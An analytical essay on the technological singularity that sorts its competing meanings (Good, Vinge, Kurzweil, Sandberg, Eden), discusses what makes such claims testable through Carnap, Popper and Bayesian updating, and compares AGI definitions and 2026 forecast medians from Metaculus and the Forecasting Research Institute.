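# Which claims about the technological singularity are defined well enough to test

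## What people have meant by the singularity

The term "technological singularity" covers several claims about radical technological change, most of which involve minds more intelligent than any human. Mathematicians use the word singularity for a point where a function breaks down, as 1/x does at zero. Physicists use it for the centre of a black hole, where the equations give infinite density and space-time curvature. Writers on technology borrowed it for a moment in history when something comparable happens to progress, intelligence or people's ability to predict what comes next, but they disagree about which. Singularity Weblog's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* starts with an 1847 comment on a mechanical calculator.

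### The founding statements

Accounts of the singularity usually start with *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary that Stanislaw Ulam wrote for fellow mathematicians after his friend von Neumann died in February 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as people know them. Ulam gives the conversation one sentence, in a paragraph about von Neumann's worry that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science. He does not date the conversation or indicate who said which part of it.

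In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good favoured building one, and he opened the article by tying the survival of man to building it early.

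The word caught on through Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traces it to an opinion article that Vinge published in 1983, but people mostly cite *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay he wrote for a NASA symposium. In it, Vinge expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He thought such minds would make progress much faster and would soon create even more intelligent minds. He called this "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

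Vinge never quite settles whether the singularity is the greater intelligence, the runaway that follows it, or the failure of the models. Early in the essay he calls superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity", but some pages later he says the essence is the "intellectual runaway".

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, popularised the idea with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. His version rests on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. According to the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg's summary in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), each stage of evolution, in biology and technology alike, produces more capable methods that are used to create the next stage, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. Kurzweil's claim is about the rate of progress, whereas Good's was about what one kind of machine could do. The rate could keep rising exponentially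 for a long time without any such machine.

### Growth, doubling times and infinities

Much of the disagreement is about the shapes of growth curves. Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth multiplies the quantity by the same factor every year, so its doubling time is constant. In super-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate keeps rising without limit, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. Some super-exponential curves also have a finite-time singularity, meaning the quantity passes every finite level before a fixed date.

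Chalmers quotes an example of a finite-time singularity from a 1996 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research work, and the researchers are AIs running on those same computers. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes one calendar year. The doublings after that take six months, three months and so on, and infinitely many fit into four years. The last column below follows this example, and the other columns start from the same level and also reach 2 after two years.

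| Years elapsed | Linear (adds 0.5 a year) | Exponential (doubles every 2 years) | Double exponential (growth rate doubles every 2 years) | Each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 8 | past every finite level |
| 6 | 4 | 8 | 128 | – |
| 8 | 5 | 16 | 32,768 | – |

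The values at the start and at year two are not enough to tell these curves apart, but by year eight the curves differ greatly.

The double exponential is super-exponential but still finite at every date. Its doublings take 2 years, then about 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6, and although they keep getting shorter, they don't shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. In Yudkowsky's example, the doublings add up to four years. A shrinking doubling time is therefore not enough for a finite-time singularity, and very small changes to an equation can determine whether one occurs. Sandberg describes work by the roboticist Hans Moravec in which a quantity X grows at the rate X(1 + log X), which gives a double exponential. If the logarithm is squared, X reaches infinity at a fixed date.

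Hardly anybody expects an actual infinity. Sandberg complains that the word "singularity" has led people to assume one and then dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. He compares growth models to theories of gravity, where physicists take infinities as a sign that the theory is being used outside the range where it applies.

"Acceleration" is also ambiguous. An exponential curve accelerates in absolute terms, adding more each year than the year before, but its percentage growth rate stays constant. Two people can therefore disagree about whether such a curve shows progress speeding up without either being wrong.

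### The demand for clarity

Critics in the 2000s called the singularity speculative, unsound, and even pseudo-scientific. In *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), Amnon Eden, a computer scientist at the University of Essex, recalls that by 2009 he and his colleagues still could not tell which arguments the critics were attacking. Accounts of the singularity disagreed about its causes, consequences and timescale. They also disagreed about whether the superior minds would be machines or altered humans, whether the singularity was an event or a period, and whether there had been others before it.

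Eden organised a track on the subject at the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy, first in Barcelona in July 2009 and again in Munich in October 2010. In the call for papers for Munich, Eden, in *Technological Singularity and Acceleration Studies*, asked for critical work on the evidence for acceleration, on the nature of an intelligence explosion, and on whatever lies beyond the "event horizon". For the same meeting Eden (2010) posed five questions:

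1. What is the singularity hypothesis, and what exactly does it claim?
2. What is its empirical content? Can anyone refute or corroborate it, and how?
3. Is a singularity a discontinuity, like a phase transition, or a long process, like the "waves" of social change in Alvin Toffler's books? Is the word even appropriate?
4. What evidence, from the history of technology or from economics, points to one by 2050?
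5. What, if anything, is accelerating, and which metrics show it?

They are good questions, and the order is sensible, since nobody can say how to refute a claim before knowing which claim it is.

In *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), Eden, Moor and colleagues used the plural in the title and gave the last of the book's four parts to sceptics. They also invited known critics to write a short rebuttal to each essay, which they printed directly after it. Eden later called this a crucial contribution to the debate.

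Even in this volume, people argue about different claims. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" to mean the same thing, a chain of events in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Among the sceptics, Theodore Modis argues that the singularity cannot happen because growth that looks exponential always turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. He says that American GDP is no longer growing exponentially and that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip, is near its end. If he is right on every count, that is a serious problem for Kurzweil, the author he names, but mostly not for Muehlhauser and Salamon. Their chain of events starts from a machine of human-level ability, and slower progress in chips or a slower economy would delay that machine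 without showing that it wouldn't lead to far more capable systems.

### Do the three schools contradict each other?

In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Yudkowsky had already tried to separate the claims. He described three schools of thought and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

The accelerating change school's core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so people can predict with fair precision when new technologies will arrive. The event horizon school, to which Yudkowsky assigns Vinge, notes that human brains have produced all technological progress so far, and argues that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from anything people know. Its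 strong claim is that nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do without being at least as smart, which makes the future after such minds "absolutely unpredictable". The core claim of the intelligence explosion school, which is Good's and Yudkowsky's own, is that technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop, because intelligence produces technology. Its strong claim is that this loop works like a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and that superintelligence arrives before physical limits stop the process.

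According to Yudkowsky, the core claims all support each other, while the strong claims "tend to contradict each other". He gives the example of someone who predicts what 2099 will be like by extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This prediction contradicts both the strong event horizon claim, that the future after that point can't be predicted, and the strong explosion claim, that progress would be much faster than Moore's law once machines did the research.

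Both contradictions are real, but they arise only if someone extends the curve past the arrival of the machines. Using the curve only to date that arrival avoids both. Vinge used it this way, basing his forecast of greater-than-human intelligence largely on the steady trend in hardware and treating what came afterward as unknown.

Yudkowsky gives no example of a conflict between the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. They do conflict if "absolutely" is taken literally, because the strong explosion claim predicts what happens after smarter-than-human minds appear. They don't conflict if the unpredictability covers only what such minds will choose to do, and not how capable they become or how fast. So Yudkowsky is right that the strong claims conflict as he words them, with no dates and no limits on scope. But all the conflicts concern the time after the first smarter-than-human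 mind, so the three schools could agree completely about everything before it.

### Nine meanings

The three schools don't cover every meaning of "singularity". Sandberg reviewed the literature and listed nine, along with some of the people who use them.

| Meaning | What it claims | Proponents Sandberg names |
|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
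| B. Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of better technology | Gary Flake |
| C. Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| D. Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates smarter-than-human intelligence | Singularity Institute |
| E. Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict from present knowledge | Vernor Vinge |
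| F. Phase transition | New forms of organisation take over, for instance when posthumans or AIs succeed humanity | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen |
| G. Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection pays more and more but destabilises the system until a crisis comes | Didier Sornette, Geoffrey West |
| H. Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-curve, and the singularity is the moment it begins to slow | The Extropian FAQ, Theodore Modis |
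| I. Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some domain becomes infinite in finite time | Few, if any; perhaps Frank Tipler |

Sandberg adds that most of the literature falls into three groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. These roughly match Yudkowsky's schools. The other entries show how widely the word's meaning varies. H is nearly the opposite of A, since someone who announces the singularity in sense H is announcing a slowdown. Yudkowsky had rejected this meaning because he held that a mere definition, with no premises or consequences, isn't a thesis.

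Whether the singularity has already happened depends on which sense is meant. David LePoire fitted S-curves to the history of physics and found the midpoint in 1925, which puts the singularity in physics, in sense H, about a century ago. Robin Hanson, an economist, describes the economic past as a series of growth modes with rapid shifts between them, and Sandberg remarks that this implies several past singularities in sense F. In sense D, the answer depends on whether a smarter-than-human mind exists yet.

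Sandberg also draws two distinctions that apply to the whole list. A singularity may be local, in one system or a small group, or global, in the economy as a whole. It may also run on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human lives or history. The term "intelligence explosion" would therefore cover events as different as a program rewriting itself over a weekend in one laboratory and a world economy whose machines improve one another for a century.

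The meanings also need different evidence. People who want to show that a singularity is coming often collect long historical series on population, economic output, inventions, and even milestones in evolution, and check whether the rate of change is rising. Sandberg points out that such data presuppose a large process already under way. They probably cannot support or undermine claims about an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, since either could begin with a machine unlike anything in the historical record. A reader could therefore accept every historical curve in Kurzweil's work and still learn almost nothing about Good's claim.

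### Settling on one sense

Chalmers takes the core meaning of "singularity" to be an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. He sets aside a loose sense, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, and a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence both go to infinity.

He also separates this from a "speed explosion", in which machines only think faster and faster. The two are logically independent. Vinge had similarly distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-equivalent mind running faster, from strong superhumanity, which is harder to describe. He wondered whether a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would ever arrive at a human insight.

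An example from Chalmers shows how much an intelligence explosion depends on speed. Each machine needs two years of its own subjective time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. After ten generations, just under four calendar years have passed, and the machines are about a thousand times as fast and 2.6 times as intelligent. If the machines gained intelligence but not speed, each generation would take two calendar years, ten generations would take twenty, and intelligence would double about every fourteen and a half years. Good's mechanism is at work in both cases, but most people would hesitate to call the slower one an explosion.

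The core sense specifies a mechanism but leaves the pace open. For the step from human-level AI to something better, and for the further step to superintelligence, Chalmers stipulates only "within decades", while noting that others would say years or days. Defining the singularity this way gives the claim premises that an opponent can deny one at a time. It also leaves out other claims, and people who worry about unpredictability or are impressed by long-run growth curves will go on using "singularity" for those.

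### Eden's formula and its counterexamples

In *The Technological Singularity* (2016), Eden admits that accounts of the singularity conflict, but concludes that every careful account of a singularity occurring by the middle of this century combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence.

Eden uses "acceleration" to mean growth in some quantity, such as intelligence, computations per dollar or economic output. He uses "superintelligence" for minds so far above the human range that IQ scores lose their meaning. "Discontinuity" means a turning point in human history, which might take a few hours or several decades. Eden compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary beyond which an outside observer sees nothing. This term is difficult because it combines two of Sandberg's meanings, the phase transition and the prediction horizon. Either can occur without the other,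 since people can foresee an abrupt change and fail to foresee a gradual one.

The formula also doesn't specify which quantity accelerates, but other authors have done so. In the philosopher David Thorstad's version of the singularity hypothesis, it is the intelligence of artificial agents. These agents improve themselves, their intelligence grows at an accelerating rate, and the result is a "fundamental discontinuity in human history". This version is narrower than Eden's and contains more claims that can be disputed.

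Not every model of the singularity includes all three parts. The "linear takeover" model in Sandberg's survey has no acceleration. Human intelligence stays constant, while machine intelligence starts far below it and rises at a constant rate. People are poor judges of differences between minds well below their own, so they notice little progress for a long time, and then the machines seem to shoot up through the human range. For example, suppose the human range runs from 95 to 105 on some scale, and machines start at 0 and gain 2 points a year. The machines take more than 47 years to reach the bottom of the human range, but only five more to reach the top.

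Eden could reply that the intelligence people perceive does accelerate here. He would have a stronger example in an economic version of the model, a growth model of Hanson's that Sandberg counts as essentially a linear takeover. In it, computers become cheaper until it pays to use them in place of workers. The economy's annual growth rate then rises at least tenfold, although technological progress does not speed up. But if acceleration in any quantity counts, somebody will nearly always find a quantity that accelerates, so requiring acceleration would exclude almost nothing.

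Eden's formula may well be accurate as a description of what people have written about the middle of this century, since Sandberg's model is a sketch with no date. But it fails as a list of what must happen before machines overtake humans, because acceleration is not necessary. Evidence of slowing progress, such as Modis offers, so cannot by itself rule out an overtaking. Slow progress delays it, as long as machines keep gaining on humans and meet no ceiling below the human level.

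Eden cites the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson as someone who accepts two parts of the formula, acceleration and superintelligence, but plays down the third, discontinuity. Chaisson measures complexity by energy rate density, the energy that passes through a given mass every second, and uses it to compare stars, living things, brains and machines. Eden calls Chaisson's view a powerful counterargument to singularity hypotheses.

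It is less clear that Chaisson denies discontinuity. In the abstract of his chapter for Eden and colleagues, he writes of an approaching singularity that is "neither more nor less significant than many other earlier singularities". He accepts that there have been many such breaks and denies only that the next one is special. Sandberg had reason to list historical uniqueness as a separate issue, because Chaisson and a believer in the singularity could agree about every measurement, and about what will happen, and still disagree about how much it matters on the scale of the cosmos. More data on energy flows would not settle that disagreement. In Chaisson's earlier figures, Sandberg saw a general upward trend that human technology has made steeper, but no curve heading for a singularity in the near future.

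The remaining part of Eden's three-part formula, superintelligence, is missing from the oldest statement of the singularity, Ulam's sentence, which includes only accelerating technology and a break in human affairs. Vinge noticed this in 1993 and remarked that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress. Eden calls the sentence von Neumann's "canonical definition", though Ulam reported only how things appeared in a conversation. Eden's group had also left superintelligence out of the definition it gave in the earlier volume, reasoning that the rest of the exposition implied it.

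Eden's other proposal holds up better. He separates the singularity of artificial superintelligence from the singularity of posthuman superintelligence, in which people merge with their technology and amplify their own minds. Different research would lead to each, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the other. Progress in brain-computer interfaces, for instance, is little evidence of whether software can design better software. Vinge listed both routes and thought amplifying human minds might well be the easier one.

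Eden also describes the machine version as often a dystopia and the posthuman version as usually a utopia. This is a fair description of how people tend to write, but it doesn't belong in the distinction, because what kind of mind emerges is a question of fact, separate from whether to welcome it. Muehlhauser and Salamon, for example, describe a machine singularity, but they expect that an intelligence explosion could benefit humanity enormously if people managed to control it.

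### The separate claims

Taken apart in this way, the word leaves six claims, each with its own burden of proof:

- Some mind will greatly exceed the best human performance in nearly all cognitive domains. This is the claim about superintelligence, and it implies nothing about how such a mind comes about or how quickly.
- The rate of technological progress itself rises over time. The claim needs a quantity before anyone can check it, and a choice between absolute and percentage rates.
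- Intelligent systems that design more intelligent successors will make machine intelligence grow rapidly. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems merely contribute to building better AI systems, is the weaker claim, and it can hold without any explosion.
- The takeoff, the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence, will be short or abrupt.
- There is a prediction horizon, a point beyond which nobody can predict the future from present knowledge.
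- Posthuman or artificial minds will succeed humanity as it now is. Writers often add that this would be a triumph or a catastrophe, which is a moral judgement and needs an argument of its own.

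## What a claim needs before it can be tested

If any of these six claims is worded too loosely, nothing could ever count against it. A claim is testable when it specifies a quantity, a scale for measuring it, a threshold on that scale, and a date or condition, and when a rival claim predicts a different result. "The singularity is near" meets none of these requirements. The table below rewrites it one step at a time, taking "singularity" to mean superintelligence. The figures are illustrative, except for 2045, which is Kurzweil's date for the singularity.

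| Version | What it still lacks |
|---|---|
| The singularity is near. | A subject, since the word has at least nine meanings |
| Machines will soon be more intelligent than any human. | A quantity: more intelligent at what? |
| AI will soon do office work better than any human. | A scale: better by whose judgement? |
| AI will soon outscore human professionals when judges grade both without knowing which is which. | A threshold: which professionals, in how many occupations? |
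| One AI system will soon outscore the best of 100 leading professionals in 95% of office occupations. | A date |
| It will do so by the end of 2045. | A rival |
| It will do so by the end of 2045, and in 25% of those occupations by 2035. Someone who expects progress to level off predicts less than 5% in both years. | Nothing |

The last version of the claim can fail in 2035, ten years before its main date of 2045. Without the rival forecast of a plateau, a believer could count any improvement in AI as a success, although people who expect a plateau also expect improvement before it. A test therefore has to use a result on which the two forecasts differ.

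Each step also loses something. Whoever said that the singularity was near may object that office work was never the point.

### Replacing a vague word

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of replacement explication. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he described it as exchanging an inexact everyday concept for an exact one, and gave four criteria for the new concept. It should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most uses. It should be exact, with explicit rules for applying it. It should be fruitful, which for an empirical concept means that it is useful for stating many general laws. And it should be as simple as the other three criteria allow.

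Carnap allowed the new concept to differ considerably from the old one. The everyday word "fish" once covered whales, and zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept because they could say far more that was true of all the animals it covered. He also held that an explication is never true or false, only more or less satisfactory, so a critic can show that a definition of the singularity is unhelpful but can't refute it. The count of occupations in the table is exact and fairly simple. It does less well on similarity, because Good's ultraintelligent machine would surpass people at far more than office work. The count would be fruitful if it helped to predict something else, such as how fast AI research goes.

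Sometimes replacing the disputed word ends the argument. In "Verbal Disputes" (2011), Chalmers proposes banning the word and asking the two sides to find a sentence without it that they still disagree about and that was part of the original dispute. If they can't, they were probably arguing about the word. He makes an exception for very basic concepts, where people may still disagree but have no other words to express the disagreement. Yudkowsky gave similar advice in "Taboo Your Words" (2008), using the example of two people who argue about whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. When they can't use "sound", one says that the tree makes acoustic vibrations and the other says that nobody has an auditory experience, so they have nothing left to argue about.

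The same ban on the word "singularity" resolves some disputes but not others. Without the word, LePoire claims only that the growth of physics began to slow in 1925, and Vinge claims only that greater-than-human minds were still to come. Each could accept the other's claim. But Kurzweil and Modis would still disagree about whether the exponential growth of computing will continue.

### Why "someday" cannot fail

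In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Karl Popper considered claims that something exists somewhere, at some time. A single example proves such a claim, but no search can refute it, because nobody can search all of space and time. "Machines will surpass humans someday" is a claim of this kind, because it sets no date. One machine could refute its denial, "machines will never surpass humans", but waiting could never prove it. By Popper's standard, the sceptic who says "never" is therefore making the riskier claim. Popper thought that claims that can't be refuted were, taken by themselves, unscientific but not meaningless.

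Bayesians treat beliefs as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in, and they reply that evidence can bear on a claim without being able to refute it. Their rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ its probability if the claim is false)

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), for example, reports forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning roughly an AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work. Assuming the panel does agree before then, the median forecast is a 50% chance that it will do so by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065.

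Suppose one person holds all these beliefs and so starts at odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If 2050 passes without AGI, the odds halve to 2 to 1, or 67%, because that outcome had a 50% chance if the claim is true and was certain if it is false. If 2065 also passes without AGI, the odds fall to even. The claim could not be refuted in Popper's sense until 2100, but by 2065 this person's confidence would already have fallen from 80% to 50%.

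The reply also works for claims that say "someday", but only if believers state in advance how they spread the probability over the years. If they push the expected date back whenever it comes close, the claim never becomes less probable. The rule also needs a rival claim for comparison, because evidence that is equally probable under both claims doesn't change the odds.

Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, proposed a test for whether a question is clearly worded. The test uses an imaginary clairvoyant who knows every physical fact about the future but refuses to make judgement calls. A question is clear if the clairvoyant can answer it without first asking what it means. "Will machines be more intelligent than people in 2045?" fails this test. The last row of the table comes much closer to passing, though the clairvoyant would still need a list of office occupations.

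### The charge of faith

Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello think that believers in the singularity have no adequate grounds for their belief. Their chapter in the Springer volume by Eden and colleagues concerns belief in events that are momentous, unseen and distant in time, such as the miracles of Christianity. They say such a belief must rest on either a valid deductive argument whose premises are each at least probable or direct perception of the event. They call belief without either of these fideism, which means belief with little or no evidence.

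They apply this to Good's argument as Chalmers reconstructed it. There will be AI at the human level; if so, there will be AI above the human level; and if that exists, there will be superintelligence. They allow a century for these predictions to come true. The argument is valid, so they attack the premises. They say the first isn't certain, because one can consistently suppose that human minds compute things that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute. They also say that no one perceives human-level AI on its way. Writing in 2012, they said that a sharp toddler was far better at conversation than any machine, and that no machine could turn the mathematical description of a function into a program, even for functions from an introductory course. They had also searched the literature for an account of how intelligence above the human level would differ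 from human intelligence and found nothing. They conclude that believers in the singularity are fideists, people who believe on faith rather than reason, but add that it may still happen.

The point about certainty is correct but proves little, since one can also consistently suppose that the sun won't rise tomorrow. Michael Anissimov, in a reply printed after the chapter, objects that decades of cognitive science suggest that the mind is an ordinary computer. His objection doesn't answer the point about certainty, because the mere possibility that the mind isn't an ordinary computer is enough to make the premise uncertain. It does bear on the chapter's next claim, that the premise isn't even beyond reasonable doubt, because scientific evidence could make that doubt unreasonable. Perception can't settle the matter, since nobody perceives a future event. The argument therefore depends on whether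 its premises are probable.

Their own examples now weaken their argument. Vinge replied at the time that the programming task sounded feasible with the computers of 2012. In May 2026, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes, the evaluation organisation METR credited an AI model with an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. If failure at simple programming was evidence against the premise, this result must be evidence for it, though it doesn't establish that AI will reach the human level at everything. The premise was therefore open to evidence all along, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that people can only hold it on faith.

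Their standard for the argument is also oddly lenient. Someone who gives each of the three steps a 60% chance meets it, but should give the conclusion only about a 22% chance (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). For the conclusion to be more likely than not, three equally probable steps each need a probability of nearly 80%. Giving the conclusion a 22% chance doesn't require faith. The charge of faith does fit people who assert the conclusion without qualification and have never estimated the probability of each step, and some people certainly do this.

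Chalmers qualified his premises with the phrase "absent defeaters", which the chapter omits. His defeaters include disasters, a lack of motivation, and deliberate prevention. The argument is therefore conditional, and one can accept it while doubting that superintelligence will ever arrive. The qualifier could also be used to excuse every missed date, because no evidence can count against the claim if people add new defeaters afterwards. Listing the defeaters beforehand avoids this problem.

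The complaint about definitions still stands. Vinge answers it with "weak superhumanity", meaning a machine that passes the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, and that runs much faster. But the chapter had already argued that speed isn't intelligence. Nobody would call aliens ultraintelligent for playing perfect chess by a known method on very fast hardware. If nobody can say what "above the human level" means, the second premise is incomplete rather than an article of faith, and nobody can give it a probability, high or low.

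Geraci's *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* traces the expectation of transcendent machines and uploaded minds to Jewish and Christian apocalyptic tradition. In the volume by Eden and colleagues, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot suggests that the hope of digital immortality helps people manage the fear of death. She grants in a footnote that this doesn't falsify the singularity hypothesis, and it couldn't, because people can believe true things for bad reasons. Her better objection is that some writers promise posthumans a bliss that humans cannot comprehend, as Maimonides did for the righteous in the world to come, and that a promise nobody can understand has little content.

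### The case against defining first

According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, people need a clearer understanding of what AGI means before they can test for it. The history of measurement suggests that this is only partly right.

In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), the physicist Percy Bridgman took the demand for definitions to an extreme by equating a concept with the set of operations people use to measure it. On this view, length measured with a ruler and length measured with light signals are two different concepts. Critics, including the philosopher Carl Hempel, objected that every new instrument would create a new concept, so a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer would measure different things. They also objected that nobody could call a procedure's result wrong, because it would be right by definition.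 For example, if intelligence were defined as the score on a particular test, nobody could say that the test measured intelligence badly.

Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist, objects to fine definitions for a different reason. Replying to Proudfoot in the volume by Eden and colleagues, he complains of "analytic nitpicking", the habit of drawing distinctions that scientists ignore because they make no practical difference. He adds that real concepts shift with time and context. He has a point about distinctions that no observation could reflect. But the word "singularity" covers both a smarter-than-human machine and a slowdown in physics, which observations could tell apart.

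In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how scientists measured temperature before they had a finished definition of it. To check that mercury expands evenly as it warms, they needed a thermometer they already trusted, and they had none. In the 1840s Victor Regnault got round this by comparing thermometers of the same type with each other. Mercury thermometers gave different readings depending on their glass, while air thermometers of different designs gave closely matching readings. This gave him a reason to prefer air without knowing the true temperature. Kelvin's theoretical definition came soon afterwards. Physicists used existing thermometers to put it into practice and then used the definition to correct those thermometers, a process Chang calls epistemic iteration.

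The lesson for AI is to start with rough measures and keep checking them against each other. Much as Regnault compared thermometers, researchers can write several definitions of AGI and see whether AI systems meet them at about the same time. But early thermometers at least gave roughly the same order from colder to hotter, and whether machine intelligence has a comparable scale is a separate question. Forecasts, unlike laboratory work, also need a definition that stays fixed until the forecast date, so forecasters should save any improvements for the next question.

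### AGI under three definitions

Forecasters have been trying out definitions of AGI for several years. Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has two long-running questions about when somebody will devise, test and publicly announce a general AI system.

The weaker question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), comes from a user named Anthony. A single system has to do four things that a typical college-educated person finds easy:

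- reliably pass a text-only Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a defunct contest for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd schema challenge, which tests whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
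- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in less than 100 hours of play.

The stronger question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a system to complete tasks that at least some humans can do. The system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which participants can send text, images and audio and the judges try hard to expose the machine. It must assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, using suitable robotic equipment. It must average 90% on a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects, with at least 75% in each, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. Both questions require one unified system that can, for instance, explain its answers, so a bundle of specialised programs would not qualify.

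The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. A footnote in the same post instead sets the threshold at top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks, which shows how easily even careful writers can change a threshold unintentionally.

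| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system | AGI on the expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human yardstick | Typical college-educated person | At least some humans | 90th-percentile professional |
| Turing test | Text only | Two hours, with images and audio | None |
| Robotics | None | Builds a model car | None |
| Cost limit | None | None | Five times human labour |
| What settles it | Evidence that one system passed | Evidence that one system passed | Agreement of more than half the panel |
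| Latest median | August 2028 | October 2032 | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, if before 2100 |

The Metaculus medians are from 26 July 2026. Five weeks earlier, the median for the weaker question was June 2028, with the middle half of forecasts running from November 2026 to March 2032. The median for the stronger question was February 2033, with the middle half running from March 2029 to June 2041. The institute's dates come from April and May 2026. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments.

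The date moves by about 22 years from the first column to the last, but the definitions don't account for all of this. The two Metaculus questions give the cleanest comparison because they draw on the same website's users, and between them the stronger definition adds about four years. The panel consists of other people, which may explain some of the remaining 18 years. The panel's date is also conditional, so quoting "AGI by 2050" as the experts' forecast leaves out a fifth of the probability. If half of an 80% chance falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only 40%, and the total doesn't reach 50% until some time between 2050 and 2065.

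The wording of a question can change forecast dates even when the definitions hardly differ. Wesney (2026), in *Futures of Intelligence*, reports that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers the median date was 2047 for machines doing all tasks and 2116 for machines being able to take over all occupations. Wesney credits the gap to "definitional choice alone". This is doubtful, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every job. The answers look inconsistent, which is a reason not to treat any of these dates as precise.

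The Decoder reported that the median forecast on the weaker Metaculus question, on weakly general AI, had moved about 25 years earlier since early 2020, to January 2026. It has since moved later. In December 2024 the median was December 2026, in October 2025 it was October 2027, and in July 2026 it was August 2028, each time about two years away.

The criteria may explain part of this. A model trained on much of the public web has very probably seen more than ten SAT exams, so it could solve every problem on the test and still not qualify. Somebody would also have to organise the Turing test, because the Loebner Prize contest no longer runs. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls this test the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only one in which people actively try to catch the machine out. Even a pass wouldn't settle much about whether a machine has general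 intelligence. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes a Turing test in which judges took the AI for the human 73% of the time, but top language models still made mistakes that few people would make, such as miscounting the letters in a word.

Under the stronger question, an AI that could run a research institute but not build a model car wouldn't count as AGI, while a system that passed all four tests but couldn't learn anything new would count. *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a tiny prediction market on Manifold, put the chance of "yes" at 76%. The market's creator will settle it by whether he or she feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI, so the result will depend on the same vague concept that Metaculus had replaced with the tests.

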